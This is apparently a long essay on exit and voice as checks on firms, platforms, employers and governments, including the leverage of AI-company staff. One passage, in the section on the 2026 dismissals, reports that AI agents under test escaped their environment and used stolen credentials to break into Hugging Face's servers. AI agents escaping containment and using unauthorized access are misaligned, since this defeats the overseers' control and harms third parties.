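This fits the game in the previous section, in which voice works on a government that values keeping the person who protests. The passenger must also have some way to leave, even if it is only driving or taking fewer trips, or the airline could keep her without sending a voucher. The airline's market power therefore helps her up to a point, because it makes her more profitable, but if the airline had a complete monopoly on a journey she had to make, she could not threaten to leave.

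The study measures complaints and replies, not whether service improved. An airline may learn from complaints that passengers are angry but still find it cheaper to apologize than to keep spare aircraft. People who live near an airline's hub may also differ from other travelers in ways that make them more likely to tweet.

### Shareholders who vote or sell

A shareholder who objects to a company's pollution can sell her shares or vote for a change. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that voting usually works better, even if shareholders care very little about other people.

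Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each, and each belongs to a different person. The company could stop polluting at a cost of $10 million, which would reduce the value of each share to $90. Its neighbors would be $30 million better off.

Selling shares is meant to lower the price until managers would do better to clean up. But the sellers need buyers, and plenty of investors don't mind pollution. If these investors will pay $97 and a clean company's shares would fetch only $90, managers who want the highest possible share price will go on polluting. Selling could work only if the price fell below $90, either because so many people sold or because the remaining investors were so wary of holding too much of one company. Each sale also replaces a shareholder who cares about the pollution with one who doesn't, much as Hirschman's declining school lost the parents who would have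 complained.

In a vote, each shareholder weighs her own $10 loss against the effect on everyone else. The neighbors gain $30 million and the other shareholders lose about $10 million, so other people gain about $20 million overall. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at one hundred-thousandth of her own, that gain is worth about $200 to her, so she votes to clean up. If most shareholders feel as she does, the company stops polluting.

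The result depends on shares being widely held. A founder who owned half the company would lose $5 million if it cleaned up, and with the same faint concern for strangers she would value the benefit to others at only $250. Shareholders must also know about the harm, vote as if their own vote might be decisive, and have a vote that binds the managers. If most shareholders care only about money, they will vote for pollution. Broccardo and colleagues find that selling shares then does more good than voting, although it generally still falls short of the best outcome.

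Real companies often fail to meet these conditions. Many shareholder resolutions in the United States are only advisory, and fund managers vote much of the stock that ordinary savers own. But a small investor can sometimes win. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on its board after several of the largest fund managers backed its candidates. Engine No. 1 had argued that ExxonMobil's strategy hurt profits as well as the climate, so its victory does not show that shareholders would have accepted a loss to protect the climate.

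Shareholders who elect directors can vote them out, so they do not need to threaten to leave. In Clark and colleagues' game, by contrast, a citizen can only protest and hope that the government would be worse off if she left.

### Online communities

Most users of online platforms have no such vote. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, distinguish "affective" voice, such as debate, which expresses feeling and tries to persuade, from "effective" voice, such as a vote, which has a binding result under known rules. Social media platforms provide plenty of affective voice, and one angry post can reach millions of people. But administrators can usually silence or remove a user without asking anyone. Schneider calls this arrangement "implicit feudalism."

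A few companies dominate online because people want to be where their friends and audiences already are, even though a user can quit a group with one click, start another for free, or copy an open-source program and run her own version. Suppose 51 friends use a platform, each gets $1 a month of value from each of the others, and a rival's better features are worth $10 a month to each of them. A user who moves alone gives up $50 to gain $10. If all 51 moved together, each would be $10 better off, but nobody wants to go first, a problem economists call lock-in.

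When a user leaves a group in disgust, the company that owns the platform may lose nothing. Frey and Schneider point out that it may even benefit, because her departure helps it build a more accurate profile of her for advertisers.

Users have sometimes won anyway. Frey and Schneider cite a revolt on the discussion site Reddit, where volunteer moderators acting together brought down the chief executive. In July 2015, they closed hundreds of popular forums after the company dismissed an employee they relied on. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of forums over new charges for outside developers. Their work still mattered to Reddit, but the company warned that it could replace those who kept forums shut, and it went ahead with the charges.

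Frey and Schneider want platforms to give ordinary users formal powers over community rules and the people who enforce them. They think communities need both debate and voting, and they don't regard debate as inferior. It is harder to explain why a platform's owner would agree. Frey and Schneider acknowledge that platforms have seen no need to grant such powers to attract or keep users, and lock-in may be enough to keep people without them. A platform would also have to stop people from voting more than once through fake accounts.

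### Why AI researchers had leverage

Employees of AI companies had no vote over their employers' policies, but for several years they were unusually hard to replace. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a contract to develop AI for the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end a rule that had forced full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration.

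In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributed such successes to a shared culture and a shortage of talent. He cited newspaper reports that AI specialists with little experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, had told researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did. In the game's terms, these employees could credibly threaten exit, and their firms depended on them.

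These victories did not give employees a lasting say. Two months after Google gave way over Maven, its staff learned of a secret project to build a censored search engine for China and had to start again with another open letter. Belfield quotes an email in which two employees called relying on individuals to resist each new project "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole."

### The threat to leave OpenAI

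Employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this leverage in 2023. On November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

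Several unusual circumstances made the threat work. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so employees didn't have to search for jobs and could move together, which nobody arranges for the 51 friends on a platform. So many colleagues had signed that it was safe to join them, and perhaps uncomfortable not to. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been little more than a name and some computer files. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, so they could have let the company collapse, but then they would have had nothing left to govern.

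The staff may not have wanted to carry out the threat. That December, Kali Hays reported in *Business Insider* that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors couldn't tell how many would leave, and they had a lot to lose if most did. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter alone may not have decided the matter.

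It is also unclear whether this counts as a successful check. The board existed to restrain the company's management, and the employees defeated it by threatening to quit. If the directors were right about Altman, the staff stopped them from correcting a problem.

### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

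An employee who resigns no longer has to fear her manager, so she can usually speak more freely than the colleagues she leaves behind. Under OpenAI's agreements, speaking freely could cost a former employee money. Researchers could still leave, and the company still lost their work, but the public and their former colleagues could not hear why they had gone.

After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises not to criticize it. It had good reason to act quickly, since its current staff also held shares and could expect to face the same terms when they left.

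### The 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

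After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it gave no details (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

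Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and they say senior executives knew about this work and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company's technicians to remove that access. They failed to, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

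The published accounts do not settle who is right. An employer can have a fair reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, and may be unable to explain it without revealing more. But the effect on other employees does not depend only on the real reason. Korbak and colleagues fear that if conduct that was normal last month can now get people fired, everyone who remains will have to guess what is allowed. Employees who can't tell which conversations are safe may avoid all of them, including ones the company would have welcomed. In the letter, they therefore ask OpenAI to set clear rules on working with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to give outside auditors continuing access.

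The letter ends with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which employees had posted online during the 2023 campaign to bring Altman back. It was almost literally true then, because nearly all of them were threatening to leave at once. Losing three researchers does not threaten the company in the same way. Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand together, which is what gave the earlier threat its force.

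### Has tech workers' leverage fallen?

Ordinary tech workers seem to have lost much of their bargaining power since about 2022. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organizers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine recall that engineers who disliked a job could once take another, so employers kept them with perks and considerable freedom. Then interest rates rose and companies cut costs. Tan says their layoffs also deliberately targeted AI ethics staff, content moderators and diversity teams, to shift power back to management. By 2025, the recruitment site Indeed had about a third fewer openings for software developers than before the pandemic.

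In Gehlbach's game, workers with excellent outside offers have little reason to organize, and Redwine remembers having to persuade tech employees in the late 2010s that they were workers at all. By her account, organizing sank to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, even though worse outside offers should have made it more attractive. The game can explain this if organizing becomes riskier at the same time, or if employers come to need their workers less.

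New efforts have begun since then, mostly over AI. *How to Seize the Means of Tech Production* (Lansing, 2026) describes early union drives at several San Francisco companies. One organizer there would speak to a newspaper only under a false name. American law forbids firing people for organizing a union, but workers know it happens.

Even a well-organized union may struggle to cause its employer a loss. The technology workers' union at the *New York Times* went on strike on Election Day in 2024 but failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations, although Belfield had argued in 2020 that tech companies could not easily hold out against their staff because their products need constant maintenance. Tan and Redwine conclude that tech workers often do not know where their leverage lies and must find it through smaller disputes. They are organizers promoting a book and have an interest in that conclusion,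 but the failed strike is evidence against their own side's strength.

By contrast, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of leading AI researchers challenging executives and influencing company policy, because the companies need their rare skills to keep improving their models. On October 2, the day after news of the OpenAI dismissals broke, Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reported a victory for the company's staff, drawing on internal messages. The researchers' scarcity gives them power as a group but evidently does not guarantee any individual's job.

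Employees sometimes want things that no single employer can grant. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They addressed the government because competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Quitting would not solve this problem. When a researcher leaves one company over its speed and joins a rival, the industry as a whole loses nothing, just as Hirschman's two bus companies lose nothing overall when they exchange dissatisfied passengers.

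The petition did not test the employees' power over their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the petition, and that Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The signatories also write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. A company that could do so would have much less to fear from researchers who threaten to leave, because their skills might no longer be scarce.

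## Does competition between jurisdictions make governments behave better?

Governments, like AI companies, treat people more carefully when they need to keep those people or their money. A merchant who disliked his king could take his money abroad, which a landowner could not do with his fields. As trade grew in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, more wealth took forms that could cross a border, such as coin, ships, company shares and bills of exchange (written orders to pay a sum, often in another city). Hirschman (1978) recalled in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that several thinkers of the time welcomed this as a new check on rulers.

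Montesquieu thought that the bill of exchange had forced princes to govern more wisely than they intended, since a prince who tried to seize a trader's fortune might find it already abroad. The Scottish economist James Steuart wrote that a statesman now needed skill as well as power. Adam Smith applied the idea to taxes. A tax collector can see and measure land, but taxing a man's capital requires prying into his private affairs, and the man can move to a country with less intrusive taxes. The work that his capital supported then stops, so the sovereign loses much more than one man's taxes.

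In the terms of Clark and colleagues' game, these merchants had a credible exit threat and the prince depended on them. Hirschman pointed out that the same threat can also stop a good policy. By the 1970s capital moved far more easily than in Smith's day, and its owners often moved it when a government proposed to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains of growth more widely. Even when such a reform survived, capital flight made it more expensive.

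After France's Socialist government nationalized banks and introduced a wealth tax in 1981, investors got money out of the country despite exchange controls. In 1983 the government turned to austerity. Capital flight explains only part of this reversal, because France also had high inflation and a large trade deficit.

Hirschman expected the threat of capital flight to put less pressure on governments in the largest and richest countries, because capitalists there feel they have nowhere better to go. They would instead try to win over public opinion and accept some reforms to show that capitalism could correct its own faults. He thought this fitted Victorian Britain and the twentieth-century United States, but admitted that it did not explain an important group of small countries.

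### Tiebout's towns

The economist Charles Tiebout made the best-known case for letting people choose among governments. If a government asks people how much they want of a public good, such as parks or policing, and taxes them accordingly, they have reason to understate their wishes and enjoy what others pay for. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that people cannot do this when the service is local, because they reveal their wishes by choosing where to live.

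His model has seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what each town taxes and provides.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not restrict where people live; everyone might live on dividends, for example.
5. No town's services help or harm another town.
6. Each package of services has a population at which its cost per resident is lowest, because something, such as land or a beach, is fixed.
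7. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to shed them.

Suppose three towns each have 200 families and 200 retired couples. The families care a lot about schools and playgrounds, and the couples care less. The table shows how much each town's services are worth to a household per year, before and after subtracting tax.

| Town | Tax | Worth to a family | Left after tax | Worth to a couple | Left after tax |
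|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowton | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,800 | $800 |
| Midton | $3,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,200 | $200 |
| Highton | $5,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |

If moving is free and there is enough room, every family goes to Highton and every couple goes to Lowton. The average family's gain from local government rises from $2,000 to $3,000, and the average couple's rises from nothing to $800. If a national government imposed Midton's compromise everywhere, the average family would gain only $2,000 and the average couple only $200.

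None of the three councils has improved anything. Tiebout stated explicitly that his local governments do not adapt to their residents, who instead pick the governments they like. His model therefore explains how people with different tastes can all get what they want, but not how a careless government can be made to recover. After Midton's collapse, its councilors would not know from the numbers alone whether to raise taxes or cut them, since families left because services were too thin and couples left because taxes were too high.

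Tiebout expected some pressure on costs. He thought that a city manager whose taxes were well above those of similar towns would soon lose their job, because anyone can compare the towns' public accounts. But this pressure comes partly from voters and officials who read the accounts, not only from people who leave.

### When moving is hard

Suppose that moving costs a household the equivalent of $1,500 a year. Families in Lowton still move to Highton, because they gain $2,000, and couples in Highton still move to Lowton, because they gain $1,800. But everyone in Midton stays, since a family would gain only $1,000 by moving and a couple only $600. Midton's council could waste almost $500 of each household's taxes before the first family left. The more it costs to move, the more a council can waste before it loses anyone.

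Jobs can keep people in a jurisdiction even when they prefer the services in another. If a parent in Lowton earns $4,000 a year more there than she could within commuting distance of Highton, she will not move for better schools worth $2,000 a year to her family. Tiebout avoided this problem by assuming that work does not affect where people live, which fits wealthy retired people better than most others.

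Services that spill over borders cause a different problem. Tiebout's example was a town that sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and so protects its neighbor's trees too. Suppose spraying costs Highton $10,000 and is worth $8,000 to Highton and $6,000 to Lowton. Highton will not spray, even though the two towns together would gain $4,000, and residents moving between them will not change that. Tiebout accepted that towns might need to combine some services in such cases.

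If Highton's schools decline, buyers will offer less for its houses, so a homeowner who leaves still bears part of the loss. In a 1999 study, Sandra Black compared Massachusetts houses on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries and found that parents paid about 2.5 percent more for a house whose school had test scores 5 percent higher. In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel argued that homeowners watch their councils closely to protect the value of their houses. The prospect of other people's exit can thus give an owner a reason to use voice, although it may also lead her to oppose cheap housing that would let poorer families in.

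### Federalism as a check

A council that wastes money through carelessness may welcome a warning, but one that wants as much revenue as possible will not. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan proposed a constitution that would restrain the second kind of government by dividing it into competing units. If Midton charges more than its services are worth, some residents will leave and take their taxes with them, so competition can partly substitute for a legal limit on taxation.

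The councils can escape this pressure by acting together. If Lowton, Midton and Highton all add $500 to every tax bill, nobody gains by moving. A national government can produce the same result by collecting the money itself and sharing it out, which is why Brennan and Buchanan were suspicious of revenue sharing.

Their theory implies that governments should be smaller where taxing and spending are more decentralized. In *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), Wallace Oates found no strong relationship of this kind across countries or American states. Jonathan Rodden's *Reviving Leviathan* (2003) offered a partial explanation. In his cross-country data, government grew more slowly where local governments raised their own taxes, and faster where they spent grants from the central government. These are correlations, and smaller government is not necessarily better, but they suggest that competition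 restrains a local government only if it depends on revenue it could lose to other jurisdictions.

The political scientist Barry Weingast built this condition into a broader theory. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism had helped England and the United States to develop by limiting the state's power to confiscate wealth. Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1996), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, listed five conditions for what they called market-preserving federalism:

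- Each level of government has its own sphere of authority.
- Regional and local governments have the main responsibility for their economies.
- The national government keeps the country a common market, in which goods, workers and capital can move.
- Governments face hard budget constraints, meaning that nobody bails them out and they cannot borrow without limit.
- The national government cannot take back the regions' powers on its own.

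A province that can block trade and movement at its borders can trap firms and treat them as it likes. A province that expects a bailout has little reason to fear losing taxpayers, just as the Nigerian railway had little reason to fear losing freight. If the center can take back the regions' powers, investors who trusted a well-behaved province may end up dealing with the center instead. Many countries that call themselves federal fall short of this standard. Montinola and colleagues named Argentina, Brazil and India, whose central governments kept too much discretion over the economy.

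They offered China as a partial success. Its economy had grown by about 9 percent a year for fifteen years without democracy or secure property rights, and they credited competition among local governments that had gained power over their economies. They acknowledged that many localities had put up trade barriers and that nothing yet guaranteed decentralization would last. In 1994 a tax reform raised the central government's share of revenue from less than a quarter to more than half in a single year. China kept growing rapidly, so either the fifth condition matters less than they thought or something else drove growth.

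Promotion may explain why local governments in China and Russia behaved differently. Russia also decentralized in the 1990s, but its local governments often protected old firms and preyed on new ones. The Chinese Communist Party could promote officials whose areas grew and remove those who got in the way, while Moscow had much less control over its governors. If this explains the difference, Chinese officials answered to their superiors at least as much as to investors who might leave. Ordinary people had less leverage than investors because China's household registration system kept many migrants from using public services in the cities where they worked.

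### Choosing with better information

In *Free to Move* (2020), the legal scholar Ilya Somin defends movement on different grounds, arguing that people make better-informed choices when they "vote with their feet" than at the polls. An American voter has roughly a one in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, so she has little reason to study the candidates' policies or question what she already believes about them. When she decides where to live, her choice determines what she gets, so she has good reason to research it.

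Somin's most striking example is the migration of millions of Black Americans out of the segregated South in the twentieth century. Many had little schooling, and southern states had barred most of them from voting, but they learned about wages and conditions in northern cities from relatives, Black newspapers and labor recruiters. They did not need to understand how a northern city worked to know that they would be treated less badly there. Their departure worried some southern employers enough that they offered modest improvements.

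Choosing between two fairly similar places is harder. A family can see that a town has good schools and low taxes but may not know whether a competent council or a profitable factory is responsible. Most people also know little about towns they have no plan to move to. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, defends Tiebout on this point. In an ordinary market, a minority of customers who compare suppliers can keep prices down for everyone, and a minority of well-informed residents may put similar pressure on town governments.

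Competition for residents who might leave helps those who can't only if the council treats everyone alike. A supermarket that cuts the price of milk to keep shoppers who compare prices also cuts it for those who don't. But a council may be able to please the residents it fears losing with a new tennis club, while leaving the roads unrepaired in a neighborhood whose residents cannot move away.

### How far people move for lower taxes

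About one in five Americans changed address each year in the 1950s, compared with fewer than one in ten in the early 2020s, and most moves are over short distances. One might expect rich people to move more readily, since they have the most tax to save and can easily afford to move.

In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), the sociologist Cristobal Young and colleagues tested whether high earners move to avoid taxes, using the tax records of everyone in the United States who reported an income of at least $1 million in any year from 1999 to 2011. About 2.4 percent of these people moved to another state in a typical year, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population. Those who moved tended to choose states with lower taxes, but much of this pattern came from moves to Florida, and other states without an income tax did not attract them in the same way. Many top earners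 are in mid-career, with a business, a spouse's job and children in school where they live, and their income often depends on being known there.

In 2012 California voters raised the state's income tax on high earners by up to 3 percentage points. In *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (2024), Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu compared departures before and after. In the year after the increase, an extra 0.8 percent of taxpayers in the new top bracket left, mostly for states with no income tax. California lost considerably more revenue from the drop in income reported by those who stayed than from these departures.

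People who are choosing a country for the first time respond much more. In the early 1990s Denmark began to offer highly paid foreigners a low flat tax for up to three years. Henrik Kleven and colleagues, in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (2014), compared foreigners who earned just enough to qualify with those who earned slightly too little. The scheme roughly doubled the number of foreigners who earned enough to qualify. They were often specialists on short contracts who had not yet settled in Denmark.

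*Taxation and Migration* (2020), a review by Kleven, Camille Landais, Mathilde Muñoz and Stefanie Stantcheva, warns against treating any single figure from such studies as a constant. Responses vary with the occupation and the size of the country, and governments can change them by taxing people who leave or by coordinating with each other. On the evidence so far, most governments have a good deal of room to tax settled residents, but they also have a reason to offer special terms to a few people who have not settled anywhere. This falls well short of the general restraint that Brennan and Buchanan hoped for.

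### Whether services improve

American schools provide the best-known test of whether competition among local governments improves what they do. Some metropolitan areas have dozens of school districts, while in others a single district covers almost everyone. Comparing them directly would be misleading, because people in a good district may resist merging it with a bad one, so good schools may themselves keep the number of districts high. In *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (2000), Caroline Hoxby looked for a cause of fragmentation unrelated to modern schools. She used streams, which once made travel difficult and often became district boundaries when early settlers drew them. She found that areas with more districts because of their streams had higher achievement and lower spending per pupil.

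Jesse Rothstein reanalyzed the data in 2007 and found that Hoxby's result depended on how she had counted streams and on other analytical choices. Hoxby defended her findings in a reply published alongside his paper. The most famous evidence for Tiebout competition in schools is therefore in doubt.

More recent research is mostly about competition from charter schools and private schools that accept vouchers. Huriya Jabbar and colleagues reviewed 92 such studies in *The Competitive Effects of School Choice on Student Achievement* (2022) and found small positive effects on average. This is evidence against Hirschman's fear that competition would make a declining school worse. But the effects varied a lot, and changing schools without moving house is much easier for a family than leaving a town.

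### Taxes on capital and weaker standards

Companies can move more easily than families, and can sometimes move their profits without moving anything else. Suppose that two countries each tax $100 billion of profits at 30 percent and collect $30 billion. One cuts its rate to 25 percent and attracts $40 billion of profits from the other. It now collects $35 billion, and its rival collects only $18 billion. When the rival also cuts its rate to 25 percent, the profits return, and each country collects $25 billion, which is $5 billion less than before. Citizens benefit if their governments had been wasting that money, but they lose if it had been paying for nurses, and neither government can raise its rate again alone without driving profits away.

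In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano examined whether 21 rich countries responded to each other's corporate tax rates between 1982 and 1999. When the average rate elsewhere fell by 1 percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this only among countries that had removed capital controls, which makes it less likely that governments were merely following a fashion. The worldwide average corporate tax rate has fallen from about 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Revenue has held up better than rates, partly because governments removed deductions and corporate profits grew.

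Much of the movement between jurisdictions happens only on paper. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. For instance, a subsidiary in a haven can own a patent and charge the rest of the company for using it. A government that loses revenue this way learns nothing about the quality of its roads or courts, because the company goes on using them. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. Whether this is the kind of collusion that Brennan and Buchanan feared or a rescue of public services depends on what one thinks governments do with the money.

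The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, describes Tiebout's article as arguably the main intellectual foundation for the pursuit of tax "competitiveness." But his argument does not apply well to companies. The households in his model pay for services they use themselves, so a town that cuts its taxes has less to offer them. A company that shifts its profits to a tax haven can keep using the services of the country where it operates.

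Governments also compete with subsidies. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Timothy Bartik reviewed research on the tax breaks that American states and cities offer to firms. He concluded that the incentives probably changed the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the firms that received them. Officials cannot tell which firms are bluffing, so they pay many that would have made the same decision without the money.

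Wildasin (2023) notes in *Open Economy Public Finance* that governments compete on more than tax rates. They may also be tempted to weaken rules that cost firms money. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati studied labor standards in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that a country's standards tended to fall when its competitors' standards fell. The pattern was stronger for enforcement than for the law itself. A government that wants to attract a factory can hire fewer inspectors instead of changing its labor code, and voters are less likely to notice.

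Competition between jurisdictions does not always lead to a race to the bottom. In a 2007 study of how American states enforce federal pollution laws, David Konisky found that states followed their competitors toward both stricter and laxer enforcement. Complying with most environmental rules costs a firm little compared with wages, transport and access to customers, so a state often gains few firms by relaxing these rules. The evidence for damaging competition is therefore much stronger for taxes on profits than for rules in general.

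### Who can leave

Some people have been kept out of places they wanted to move to. Hirschman argued, against economists who praised voting with one's feet, that differences in income and wealth make this power unequal, and that racial discrimination had made it more unequal in the United States. He blamed unequal exit for creating ghettos and partly ruining the big cities. He suggested that the ideal of free exit might have been closer to reality among the forest peoples of central Brazil and central Africa, where anyone unhappy with one band could join another, though these peoples had been no match for societies with a central state.

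In Tiebout's model, towns that have reached their best size keep newcomers out through zoning laws and agreements among real estate agents. He also noted in passing that people want to live among "nice" neighbors, which many American agents and homeowners in 1956 took to mean white neighbors.

*Was Postwar Suburbanization White Flight?* (Leah Boustan, 2010) estimated how many white residents left northern and western cities in response to Black migration. White families were already leaving for newer houses and shorter drives to suburban jobs, so Boustan isolated the effect of migration by using changes in southern farming that pushed Black workers north along established routes, regardless of conditions in the cities. She found that each Black arrival between 1940 and 1970 led to about 2.7 white departures. Those who left took their taxes with them. Moving to the suburbs could also put them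 outside a school desegregation order, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974) that judges could not generally make Detroit's suburbs take part in desegregating the city's schools.

Somin replies that such cases call for more freedom to move. Black southerners gained by leaving, and he blames zoning for keeping poorer people out of places that would suit them better. An experiment in the Seattle area supports the claim that many people stay in poor neighborhoods because of obstacles they could overcome with help. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (2024), Peter Bergman and colleagues took families who already had housing vouchers and gave a randomly chosen group help with finding a home, dealing with landlords and paying initial costs. In that group, 53 percent moved to neighborhoods where poor children had done well in the past, compared with 15 percent of the others.

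This is Warren's enabled exit in practice, and it clearly helped the families that moved. It does less for neighbors who stay, and it works only as long as residents of the better neighborhood don't leave in turn. Funding schools from state or national taxes protects those who stay more directly, because departing residents then take less money with them. But it also softens the budget constraint that Weingast's argument and Brennan and Buchanan's both relied on, so the more a council's poorest residents are protected from the effects of exit, the less pressure exit puts on the council.

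### Cities that people choose to join

Some reformers want to create new jurisdictions instead of waiting for old ones to compete. The economist Paul Romer proposed "charter cities," built on empty land under new rules, so that people in a badly governed country could move somewhere with better laws without emigrating. He hoped that a trusted foreign government would guarantee the rules. In 2011 Honduras amended its constitution to allow such cities, but Romer withdrew the next year, after the government made an agreement with investors without consulting the oversight board he was meant to lead.

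The Supreme Court struck down the first law in October 2012. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the project, Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed the law two months later, and in 2013 it created a similar system of Employment and Economic Development Zones (ZEDEs, from the Spanish). The best-known zone is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, which an American company runs with backing from Silicon Valley investors. Próspera describes itself as similar to a municipality, not a separate state. It can write its own commercial, labor and environmental rules, subject to approval by a national committee.

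The zones were supposed to meet Weingast's fifth condition, a guarantee that the national government could not take back their powers. The investors' *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits*, which Honduras Próspera filed in 2025, relies on a promise of 50 years of legal stability and on a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that upheld the zones. But in 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who opposed the zones, and in 2022 Congress repealed the zone law. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones' legal basis unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). Próspera ZEDE maintains that the ruling cannot apply retroactively, as five dissenting justices argued, and that an international trade treaty protects its legal framework.

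Investors cannot take their buildings with them, so their threat to leave weakens once they have built. The investors in Honduras turned instead to arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, where a tribunal can order a state to pay damages. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts their claim at $10.8 billion, which is more than a quarter of what Honduras produces in a year. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but the investors had already filed their claim. Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, reversed course to attract investment, and Honduras formally rejoined in August 2026 (ICSID, 2026).

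Próspera was still operating in 2026, although its legal position was contradictory. In July the economy minister signed an agreement recognizing it as a partner in dealing with foreign investors, according to Pineda (2026) in *Próspera*, an editorial that condemns the deal. In September the state's attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions against two men connected with the zone, one of whom had just taken an oath as its "civil prosecutor." Aspra maintains that nothing done under the zone law is legally valid, Quintero (2026) reports in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. The day after the complaint, Próspera responded by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). In September, Cruz (2026) was still telling foreign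 investors in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones were legally void.

People who move to Próspera choose to accept its rules, but Hondurans who live nearby did not choose to have it there. Pineda says Próspera is planning projects on the land of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without consulting them. A 50-year guarantee gives investors confidence that the next election won't change the rules, but it also leaves voters with no say in them. Hondurans used their votes against the zones, and they may have to pay the investors billions of dollars as a result.

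## Does emigration weaken bad governments or protect them?

A family that moves to another town in the same country can still vote in the next national election. An emigrant usually stops taking part in her country's politics, so a bad government may be glad to see her go. But in a 1778 letter, the French economist and minister Turgot wrote that because America now offered a refuge to the oppressed of every nation, European governments would have to become just and enlightened. Hirschman quotes the letter in his 1978 essay on the state and observes that Turgot treated the state like a firm that improves when it loses customers.

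Either effect is plausible. Suppose five neighbors all dislike their government but differ in courage. Anna would march alone, Ben would march if one other person did, Clara if two did, David if three did and Eva if four did. If Anna marches, Ben joins her, then Clara, and soon all five are marching. If Anna emigrates instead, Ben has nobody to follow, so her departure protects the government from protest even though the other four still dislike it.

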